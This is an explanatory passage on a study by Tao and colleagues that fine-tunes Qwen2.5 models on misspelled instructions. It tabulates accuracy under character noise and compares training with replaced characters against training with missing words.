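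Training on misspelled text addresses both the misspelling and how the tokenizer splits it. Tao and colleagues replaced characters in some of the instructions used to fine-tune two Qwen2.5 models. The table compares the models' accuracy after ordinary training and after this noisy training, at three rates of character noise in the test.

| Model and task | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
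| 1.5 billion, news topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion, film reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion, news topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion, film reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Noisy training helped in all four cases at a noise rate of 30%, where most words contain an error. At 10%, it helped in two cases and hurt slightly in the other two. Accuracy on clean text fell by three or four points in two of the four cases, though the paper describes it as essentially unchanged.

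In another experiment, Tao and colleagues continued training several language models on noisy text and again measured how much character noise changed their predictions. Training on replaced characters reduced the average change from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words also reduced it to 0.17, although such text contains no misspellings and the remaining words keep their usual tokens. The first average covers nine models and the second covers six, so they may not be exactly comparable. But if the result holds, much of the benefit of noisy training comes from learning to rely on the surrounding words rather than from learning the tokens of particular misspellings.
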